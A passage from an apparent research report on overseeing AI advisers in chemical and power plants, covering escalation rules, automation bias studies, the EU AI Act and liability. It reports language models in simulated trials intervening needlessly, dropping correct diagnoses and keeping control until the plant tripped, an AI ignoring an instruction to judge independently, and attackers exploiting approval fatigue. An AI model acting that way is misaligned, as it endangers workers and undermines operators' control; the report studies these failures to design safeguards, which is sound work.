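Green's evidence comes from government decisions, and human oversight may work better in control rooms. An operator who follows bad advice may see the pressure rise within minutes, whereas a judge who follows a bad risk score may never learn that it was wrong. Plants can also rehearse responses to alarms. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing a critical alarm and timed the response. Operators succeeded in all 98 drills, taking about two to seven minutes on average against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.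 The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 3%, well under the 10% implied by the usual credit of 0.1.

Green would keep human oversight but require agencies to produce evidence that it works, and let the public review that evidence, before the algorithm came into use. The drills provide such evidence for ordinary alarm response, but the operators knew the alarm was real and had no adviser telling them otherwise. A drill for AI oversight would have to include wrong advice and measure how often operators rejected it and still saved the plant within the time limit.

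## How should oversight and escalation be designed?

Operators are less likely to follow wrong advice if they have to diagnose the fault before they see the AI's answer. But in experiments this has not made people more accurate overall, and it takes time, so it suits faults that develop over hours. When a plant will trip within minutes, more depends on whether engineers have decided beforehand which faults the AI may address, when it must call for help, and what the plant does if nobody answers.

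Alhazmi proposes five safeguards, each responding to a problem that arose when language models ran the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The table lists them in the order they would apply.

| Safeguard | What went wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Block any intervention while a forecast shows the plant staying within its limits and on target by itself | The models intervened in 40 of 60 runs that needed no action |
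| Keep a verified diagnosis until new readings contradict it | The models abandoned correct diagnoses |
| Check whole sequences of actions as well as single ones | Actions that each passed the checks tripped the plant together |
| Compare the plant's response with the predicted response | Vessel levels swung for hours after the models' changes |
| Hand over to an operator or a safe operating state when the two diverge | The models kept control until the trip |

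### Before the advice

A plant can decide fault by fault what the adviser may do. For the failed reflux pump, the screen should show the response sheet at once, without waiting for a language model. When the pressure gauge reads low, the reading looks normal to the operator and there are hours to respond, so an adviser has time to add something useful. If nobody has tested the adviser on a fault, it could suggest checks but no corrective action.

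ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, recommends limiting the AI to advice at first and giving it more authority as it proves reliable, with a tested way to return to manual control. But its reliability will take longest to establish on rare faults, where operators most need help.

Alhazmi's first safeguard is software that simulates the next few hours with no action and blocks any intervention if the simulated plant recovers by itself. Instructing the models to hold back did not work in the trials, so the rule has to be in ordinary code that the model cannot bypass.

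Alhazmi tried a cautious version of the gate in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios. The table shows the share of time that the AI managed the plant without handing control to an operator.

| | No gate | Cautious gate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast includes the disturbance | 1.00 | 0.408 |
| Forecast does not include it | 0.845 | 0.395 |

0.408 of a 48-hour run is less than 20 hours, so an operator would have to run the plant for the other 28. That is a lot of manual operation for a system that is supposed to save work. But these figures can't show whether the gate is worth having, because a handover is a good result if the AI would otherwise have done harm. Alhazmi therefore wants designers to judge any gate by how much risk it removes as well as how long it leaves the operator in control. A gate is less of a burden when the AI only gives advice, since the operator is already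 running the plant and just receives fewer recommendations.

A gate can also block good advice. If the simulation leaves out a leak, it will forecast a steady level, and the gate will block a recommendation to isolate the drum. A check in Alhazmi's software could help. It takes the plant's state from an hour ago, simulates forward without disturbances, and compares the result with the current readings. If they differ, the forecast has left something out, and the gate should let the recommendation through. Even when the gate blocks a recommendation to intervene, the operator should still see the diagnosis and the warning.

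### In the advice

For the overheating reactor described earlier, with either a stuck cooling valve or a fouled surface, useful advice might read:

- Likely cause: fouled cooling surface. Also possible: cooling valve stuck nearly closed.
- Evidence against fouling: the cooling water leaves at 40 °C. With fouling, it should leave at about 25 °C.
- Check that would settle it: read the cooling water flow at the pipe. About 6 kg/s means fouling, and about 1.5 kg/s means a stuck valve.
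- Do now: cut the feed by a third. This is reversible.
- Hard to undo: a shutdown for cleaning. Wait for the flow reading first.

An explanation that only supports the favoured cause can lead operators to worse decisions when that cause is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had online workers judge product reviews or answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but tended to make them less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score.

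In a pilot, the harm was smaller when the software also highlighted the evidence for the other answer. Bansal and Wu's team then showed evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low, as it was for seven of its eight mistakes on the reviews. People agreed with the low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy still didn't improve significantly.

Naming a favourite at all may lower the amount of evidence people demand. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to decide whether a theme was present. They measured each person's threshold for saying yes as

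c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes that the person accepted, F is the share of false ones they accepted, and Z converts each share to a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a threshold of 0.64. If those shares rise to 60% and 15%, the threshold falls to 0.39, although the person is no better at telling real themes from false ones.

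An AI recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The threshold still fell by 0.21 when people could explore rival interpretations alongside the recommendation. It stayed close to the no-AI level only when people explored the evidence without a recommendation, and they then took 48.5 seconds per puzzle instead of 28.9. Accuracy was about the same in every group. A lower threshold isn't always bad, because missing a leak may be worse than investigating a false alarm. But the result suggests that listing rival causes will not by itself stop people from favoring the one at the top.

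The line about the flow reading is probably the most useful part of the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. It takes an operator seconds to compare one flow reading with two expected values.

The advice should also stay stable unless the evidence changes. In Alhazmi's trials, a rule against dropping diagnoses could have corrected at most the seven runs in which the main model found the right cause but did not end with it. If applied too early, the rule would lock in a wrong first diagnosis, so Alhazmi would protect only verified diagnoses. When the diagnosis does change, the screen should show which reading changed it.

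### At the decision

The simplest form of oversight is an approve button. It takes seconds to use, but people get used to pressing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both describe this problem, known as approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

An alternative is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave them suggestions. Some saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button.

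| | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think first raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but made almost no difference overall. The figures imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were wrong about one time in five (5 ÷ 24). This estimate is rough, because the small loss could be due to chance, but it suggests that forcing people to think first is most worthwhile when the AI is unreliable.

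Later experiments found similar trade-offs. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. In one version, participants saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when the advice appeared from the start. But in another 1.9% of decisions, the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no warning appeared. A control-room screen should therefore show the evidence against a diagnosis even when the operator and the AI agree.

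In another of their experiments, people could choose when to see the advice. They asked for it in about a quarter of trials and then tended to follow it, but overall accuracy did not change. This result counts against the proposal from the formaldehyde experiments to hide suggestions until the operator requests them.

If the operator gives a diagnosis first, the AI may copy it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both orders with 70 physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored without AI. When the physicians entered their own answers first, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in the AI's list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen any answers. The AI did this despite an instruction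 to analyse the case independently. A plant can prevent this by hiding the operator's diagnosis from the model until the model has produced its own.

Whether people should see AI advice before or after working on a problem alone may depend on how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. People given 10 minutes did better with a language model from the start, while those given 30 minutes did better if they began alone. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports a similar experimental result, with people under time pressure answering faster and about as accurately when the AI's recommendation came first.

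None of these experiments involved plant operators, and thinking first does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three versions of the method failed to reduce bias. Still, asking the operator for a one-line diagnosis before showing the AI's does little harm when a gauge drifts over three hours, but it could use up the time needed to start the standby pump when a reflux pump fault leaves only seven minutes.

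A second person can also check the advice. If two people each follow half of all wrong advice and judge independently, they would both follow only a quarter of it (0.5 × 0.5). But a supervisor who reads the same explanation and sees that a colleague has approved the advice is not judging independently, and the share they both follow could stay close to half. A technician who reads the flow meter at the pipe gives a better check. Finding a technician takes time, so this check suits steps that are hard to undo and can wait.

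Long sequences need hold points, planned stops where the next step stays locked until a chosen reading reaches its expected value. In the trial where five needless changes drained the stripper, the simulation check covered only the next six hours, and the trip came 6.9 hours after the last change. The software already required at least 15 minutes between decisions, but that was not enough to prevent the trip.

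A hold point could have kept the later changes locked until the stripper level settled. Alhazmi's software already showed the models how the plant had responded one and two hours after each recent action, but nothing made them wait for the result. Hold points delay the response, and the plant must be able to run safely during the wait. For example, a sequence should never pause at a point where a tank is losing pressure.

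### After the action

Once someone has acted on the advice, software can compare the plant's behaviour with what was predicted. Suppose a simulation shows that the reactor will stop warming within three minutes of a feed cut. If it is still warming after five, the diagnosis or the simulation is wrong, or the feed valve is faulty. The adviser's next recommendation would probably rest on the same error, so control of the response should pass to someone or something else.

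One option is safe parking, a method that Alhazmi takes from Gandhi and Mhaskar (2009). It moves a disturbed plant to an intermediate operating point where it can run safely, such as its lowest stable production rate, instead of tripping it. This gives people time to find the fault. However, engineers have to specify the faults and the switching rules in advance, so people still have to handle unforeseen faults.

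Handing over to a person takes time as well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where staff could make up for the AI's technical limits. When staff chose to step in, chats lasted 9.5% longer than chats handled by people from the start. The increase was larger when the software triggered the handover, though staff may have chosen easier chats to take over. Handling a customer service chat is also far simpler than running a reactor. Still, operators should be able to take over before the software triggers a handover, and the screen should then list what the AI has changed and the previous settings.

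### An escalation rule for lost cooling

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule for software agents, under which an agent escalates if the chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. The agent can then pause until someone replies, but a reactor cannot, so a plant's rule also needs a time limit and a default action.

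In the overheating reactor, the cooling falls 42 kilowatts short. Suppose the contents absorb 4,200 kilojoules for each degree they warm. The temperature then rises by 42 ÷ 4,200 = 0.01 °C per second, or 0.6 °C per minute. With a high alarm at 75 °C and a trip at 90 °C, there are 25 minutes between the two. A real reaction may speed up as it warms, so engineers would have to allow for less. An illustrative rule could be:

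| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The reactor passes 75 °C with the cooling loop at its maximum, or stays more than 1 °C above its forecast for two minutes after a corrective action |
| Message | Temperature, minutes to the trip, possible causes, cooling water flow, proposed action |
| First recipient | The control-room operator, who has five minutes to accept the action, choose another or refuse |
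| Second recipient | The shift supervisor, who has three more minutes if the operator has not replied |
| Default | With no reply after eight minutes, the basic control system cuts the feed by a third |
| Backstop | At 83 °C, the basic control system begins a controlled shutdown, whatever anyone has replied |

The safety instrumented system still trips the reactor at 90 °C, and no part of this rule can change that.

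After eight minutes without a reply, the reactor would be at about 80 °C. Once the material already in the reactor has reacted, cutting the feed by a third reduces the heat generated from 168 to 112 kilowatts, which is less than the 126 kilowatts the weakened cooling can still remove. The default therefore does not depend on the AI's diagnosis, because it works for either a stuck valve or a fouled surface. If the default fails, the backstop leaves about 12 minutes for a controlled shutdown.

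Ordinary control code should run the triggers and the default. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within legal limits, follows the same principle so that an agent cannot suppress or bypass an escalation. Escalations should also go to specific recipients, since a message to the whole shift may leave everyone expecting someone else to answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises naming the person or role that owns each decision.

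Cutting the feed by default reduces production, and a false reading could trigger the cut when the reactor is working normally. The cut could also surprise an operator who is busy with another fault, so the screen should show a countdown and let the operator cancel the cut with one action.

### Too many escalations

An adviser that escalates too readily can recreate the alarm flood it was meant to relieve. Suppose a plant has 200 harmless disturbances and one serious fault each month, and the adviser escalates 10% of the harmless ones and 95% of the serious ones. Operators would get about 20 false alarms for every real one. Because an error rate that sounds tolerable can produce this many false alarms, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls for an estimate of how many cases will reach a person.

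Escalations also come in clusters, because one fault can cause many symptoms. An adviser that treated each symptom of a failed reflux pump separately would send several requests in the middle of an upset. The adviser should instead keep one open request per disturbance, update it, and send a new alert only when the recommended action or the deadline changes.

Microsoft has argued for escalating only uncertain or high-impact actions, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. The same document warns that attackers could deliberately cause approval fatigue. In a plant, an attacker who falsified a few sensor readings might hide a real warning among requests that looked routine.

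*Law at the Speed of AI* would limit the rate of escalation and, when there are too many escalations, narrow what the AI may do or require a second approver. In a control room, a second approver would add work when operators are already busy. Narrowing the AI's role would be better, for instance by having it sort alarms and stop proposing optional changes. Escalations under urgent rules, such as the one for lost cooling, should not count towards the limit.

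### Practice, drills and records

Operators can take over from an AI adviser only if they can still run the plant without one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends regular practice without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, audits and planted test cases. Many of these measures keep working when people are too tired to notice that their judgement has slipped. A plant could switch the adviser off for some simulator sessions, which would keep operators in practice without withholding help during real faults.

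Drills should also include several kinds of wrong advice, because the Berlin students who had seen an aid miss faults were no better at catching its wrong diagnoses. The drills should be run on a simulator, since deliberately wrong advice at a running plant could cause an accident. They should also include correct advice, or operators will learn to reject all advice.

An overall score from such drills can be misleading. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that anyone can earn a certain score by copying the AI. They call this the AI floor, c, and calculate the chance of success as

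P = c + (1 − c) × F

where F is the chance that the person succeeds through their own skill. If the adviser is right in 16 of 20 drills, c is 0.8. An operator who catches only half of its errors would score 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. The plant should therefore report two other figures: how often operators rejected wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. Peh and colleagues also test people's own understanding with the AI switched off. After a drill, a trainer could do this by blanking the adviser's screen and asking what the plant will do next.

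Rejected advice is easy to lose. If an operator refuses to lower a setpoint, nothing changes, so the plant's log records nothing. The adviser's software has to save the recommendation, the readings at the time, the operator's response and the reason for it. A technician should later add the cause found during the repair, because without it nobody can tell whether the operator was right to refuse.

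These records can show when operators approve advice carelessly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests counting how often people approve without opening the evidence, although the Berlin experiments showed that people can open a reading and still not take it in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue. If operators accept 60% of recommendations early in a shift and 90% at the end, and the advice has not improved, they have probably stopped checking.

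*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording every approval under a person's name. That may discourage careless approval, but it could also make operators afraid to disagree with the AI, since following it may be easier to defend after an accident than overruling it. ISACA wants operators to have an override that they are trained and authorised to use. To make that authority real, managers must not punish an operator for reasonably refusing advice that turns out to have been right.

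## What do regulators and standards require, and who is responsible?

The law requires few of the safeguards in the previous section. The EU's AI Act will make some of them compulsory from December 2027, but only for certain kinds of plant, and it is unclear whether these requirements will cover AI that only gives advice. Older rules on plant safety already apply, though they suit equipment that behaves the same way every time. If bad advice leads to an accident, the company that runs the plant usually bears most of the legal responsibility.

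### Guidance from cyber agencies

The most detailed official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It sets out four principles:

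1. Understand the particular risks of AI and train staff in them.
2. Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job.
3. Decide who is responsible for the AI, how to test it and which rules apply.
4. Build in human oversight and failsafes.

All of this is voluntary, and the document creates no legal duties.

The agencies warn that language models can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They expect plants to use the models mostly on business networks, with data exported from the control system. They do accept AI that supports an operator's decisions. An AI adviser is hard to classify as either supporting or making decisions, because the operator formally decides but may simply adopt the adviser's answer. The agencies recognise that false information could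 lead to unsafe operating conditions, but give no error rate above which a plant should not use an adviser.

CISA and its partners suggest that when AI only makes recommendations, plants put them through their existing process for approving changes. That could work for a maintenance plan, but it would be too slow for a failed reflux pump that will trip the plant in seven minutes. When AI acts on the plant directly, they want a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

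They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Their remedies include training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or a technician's own senses. The plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the level of poor AI performance that triggers the switch should be set in advance.

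The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of the plant. They extend this responsibility beyond the operator and want companies to define the duties of everyone from the model's developers to its users, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an accident. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and to let the plant switch AI features off.

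In May 2026, six of the nine agencies published further guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers AI agents in ordinary IT systems and refers plants back to the 2025 document for governance. But its main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A plant that followed it would not let an agent change setpoints during an upset.

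Under the same guidance, people, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. It also recommends that an uncertain agent stop and escalate. In a plant, this would also require a time limit and a default action.

### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this category to components used by companies that a member state has formally identified as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the same AI system would therefore fall outside the category at any other company.

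| Plant | Could an adviser there be high-risk as part of critical infrastructure? |
|---|---|
| Chemical plant | No, because the Act does not list the chemical industry |
| Oil refinery | No, because the draft guidelines leave out the oil sector |
| Nuclear power station | Not on the nuclear side, but possibly in the electrical equipment |
| Other power station, waterworks or gas-processing plant | Yes, if the company is officially critical and the adviser is a safety component |

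Most of the plants in the experiments described earlier would be outside this class, including the acetone plant and the Tennessee Eastman process. A refinery like Toledo would also be outside it, no matter how dangerous its faults were.

An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, such as some pressure equipment. That might cover AI built into a boiler's controls, but would rarely cover a separate program in the control room.

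### Is an adviser a safety component?

The answer depends on a definition that the EU changed in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now counts as a safety component if it meets either of two tests:

- Purpose: the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Failure: people or property would be in danger if it failed or malfunctioned.

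The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

The amended Act excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", but the exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. It seems unlikely to cover an adviser that helps operators stop a boiler from overheating, since that is a matter of safety. In the Berlin experiments, up to 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. This is good evidence against the argument a vendor could make that its software endangers nobody because the operator makes the decision.

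The European Commission's draft guidelines, which date from before the amendment, point both ways. They exclude AI that is merely "supportive" or "informational", yet they also make clear that adding a human to the process does not change a system's class. Their examples from electricity grids are hard to reconcile:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
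| Warns the control centre of a coming outage so that an operator can switch loads | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |

All three systems inform a person, who then decides what to do. The Commission excludes the outage warning partly because a false warning would not itself cause an outage. This reasoning leaves out the operator, who might cause an outage by switching loads in response to the false warning.

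The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A vendor could cite the safety instrumented system, which trips the plant whatever the adviser recommends, but only for the faults that system covers. It might protect against an overheating boiler but not against a leak in a nearby pipe.

Under the amended wording, an AI system that advises power-station operators on how to respond to a dangerous upset is probably a safety component, while one that only looks up maintenance manuals probably is not. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the European Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

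### What high-risk status would require

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly in systems that give recommendations for people to act on. Its drafters therefore clearly expected some purely advisory systems to be high-risk.

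However, the Berlin experiments showed that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, so a company could run an awareness course without testing how its operators respond to wrong advice.

Other duties may have more effect. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, which would push them towards publishing the error rates that are now missing. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

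These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Now | Companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for safety components of regulated products |
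| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems used by public authorities |

The literacy duty covers chemical plants and refineries too, but it does not require staff to reach any particular level.

Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses them. A vendor that sells its first adviser in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same type without meeting those duties. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the adviser's language model would end the exemption. There is a strong case that it should, because a new model can change the advice completely even if every screen looks the same.

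### What plant standards already demand

Plants outside the AI Act's high-risk class still have to meet ordinary safety rules. The main standard for safety instrumented systems is IEC 61511. A company following it must specify what each safety function does and how much it reduces risk, test it regularly, and analyse the effects of any modification before making it. Most of these requirements don't apply to an AI adviser with no connection to the safety system. But if the company also claims that the operator's response reduces risk, the adviser matters indirectly because it may influence that response.

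Putting a language model inside the safety system would be much harder to justify. IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, advises against using AI to correct faults in any safety function that is allowed to fail at most once in 100 demands.

Under ISA-18.2, a widely used American standard for alarms, companies document each alarm's likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator's response and the time available for it. An AI adviser can draw on these records. But if it also hides or reorders alarms when many sound at once, it changes the system engineers reviewed. Conventional software hides alarms by fixed rules that an engineer can check in advance, whereas a language model may give a different result each time.

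Management-of-change rules require a company to review changes before making them. In the US, the workplace safety regulator OSHA applies such a rule to plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals. Before changing technology, equipment or procedures, the company must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and who authorised it, and must train the affected staff. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the old one's specification.

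Installing an adviser that operators rely on during upsets should count as a change. Whether a vendor's update to the model also counts is less clear. Kim's tests are a reason to doubt a vendor who might call the update a replacement in kind because the product has the same name and purpose. In those tests, two models from the same company reacted to corrections in opposite ways. An update also weakens earlier test results, because any error-free cases the vendor has collected are evidence about the old model.

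An AI model can also give different answers to the same question, as the Australian Signals Directorate warns. OSHA requires companies to write operating procedures, including for emergencies, and to certify every year that these are current and accurate. A company cannot certify steps that the AI generates only after a fault occurs. It could instead review the limits on the AI, for instance by approving a fixed list of actions that the AI may recommend for each fault.

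None of these rules directly covers AI advice that varies or updates to the model. CISA and its partners note that most international AI standards are for ordinary IT and that AI may not meet the safety certification requirements of industrial plants.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have begun to fill this gap with technical report TR 5469, published in 2024. It classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well existing methods can show that it is safe. An AI adviser outside the safety system would usually count as AI that can affect a safety function indirectly. ISO and IEC plan to add requirements in a further document, TS 22440.

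### Nuclear plants and electricity grids

In the US, only licensed operators may manipulate a nuclear reactor's controls, so an AI may advise them but not replace them. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly recommended judging an AI system by both its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. Under that approach, an AI that only gives advice could still need strict safeguards if its advice concerned reactor cooling.

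North American reliability standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the grid. A certificate shows that an operator can run the system, but not that they would notice a wrong diagnosis from an AI.

### When the operator follows wrong advice

Suppose a drum at a European chemical plant is leaking acetone. The AI adviser misdiagnoses the falling level reading as a gauge fault and recommends recalibrating the gauge. The operator agrees, the leak continues, and the vapour catches fire, burning a contractor and damaging a neighbour's house. The details would vary between countries, but the law would treat the four parties roughly as follows.

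The company running the plant, as the employer, would usually bear the most responsibility. Under EU workplace safety law, an employer that hires outside experts is still responsible for protecting its workers, and the same is probably true of one that buys software. Employers are also generally liable for harm that employees cause through carelessness at work. Investigators would want to know whether the company had tested the AI adviser on leaks, and whether operators had enough time and an independent reading to check its advice. In a British prosecution, the company would have to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

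Operators, like other employees, must take reasonable care, but they need not always be right. If a second gauge clearly showed the leak and the operator's training required them to check it, following the AI's advice could be negligent. If they had only 30 seconds and no other reading, following it was probably not negligent. An approval recorded under the operator's name does not settle whether they were negligent, though it may lead others to blame them, as critics of human oversight fear.

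The employer's claim against the vendor depends mainly on their contract, which may cap the vendor's liability. The contractor and the neighbour could rely on the EU's new Product Liability Directive in claims against the vendor, because it treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under this directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. A court can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. The operator's mistake would not reduce what the vendor owes the injured person.

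But an adviser is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong diagnosis does not necessarily make it so. A warning to check every answer would give the vendor only limited protection. The vendor's position would be much worse if it knew that the adviser often mistook leaks for faulty gauges and had not told its customers.

The **model developer**, the company that trained the language model, is the party least directly connected to the accident. The maker of a defective component can be liable under the directive, but the error might have come from the vendor's summary of the plant data or an outdated drawing rather than from the model. If the adviser were high-risk under the AI Act, the vendor and the model's supplier would need a written agreement on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply.

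A plant that builds its own adviser from a general-purpose AI system has no vendor to share the blame. If the adviser is high-risk, the plant takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must tell the plant about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

### When the operator rejects right advice

If the adviser correctly reports the leak but the operator blames the gauge and dismisses the report, the fire and the injuries are the same.

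The employer would still be responsible for the plant's safety, and might find its case harder to defend. It could hardly claim that nobody could have known about the leak, because the logs would show that its own system had identified it before the fire.

Whether the operator acted reasonably depends on what they knew at the time. Doubting the adviser's correct leak report would be understandable if its five earlier reports that month had all been false, but not if the operator had ignored a second gauge that confirmed the leak. An investigator can tell these cases apart only if the logs include the false reports as well as the correct one.

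The vendor would have a good defence, since its advice was right. An injured person could still argue that so many false reports, or a badly designed screen, made the product unsafe. The model developer would bear little responsibility.

Operators can therefore point to the vendor if they follow wrong advice, but have to defend their own judgement if they reject right advice. This gives them a reason to follow the adviser even when the plant's readings contradict it. In the earlier failure-rate calculation, an adviser that was wrong a third of the time led to failure in 22.8% of cases if operators followed half of its wrong advice. If fear of blame raised that share to 80%, the failure rate would rise to 29.7%.

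Article 14 would require a high-risk system to let its overseers disregard its advice, but it does not protect them from discipline if the advice proves right. Employers would have to provide that protection, for instance by stating in their disciplinary rules that they will judge a refusal by the readings available at the time.
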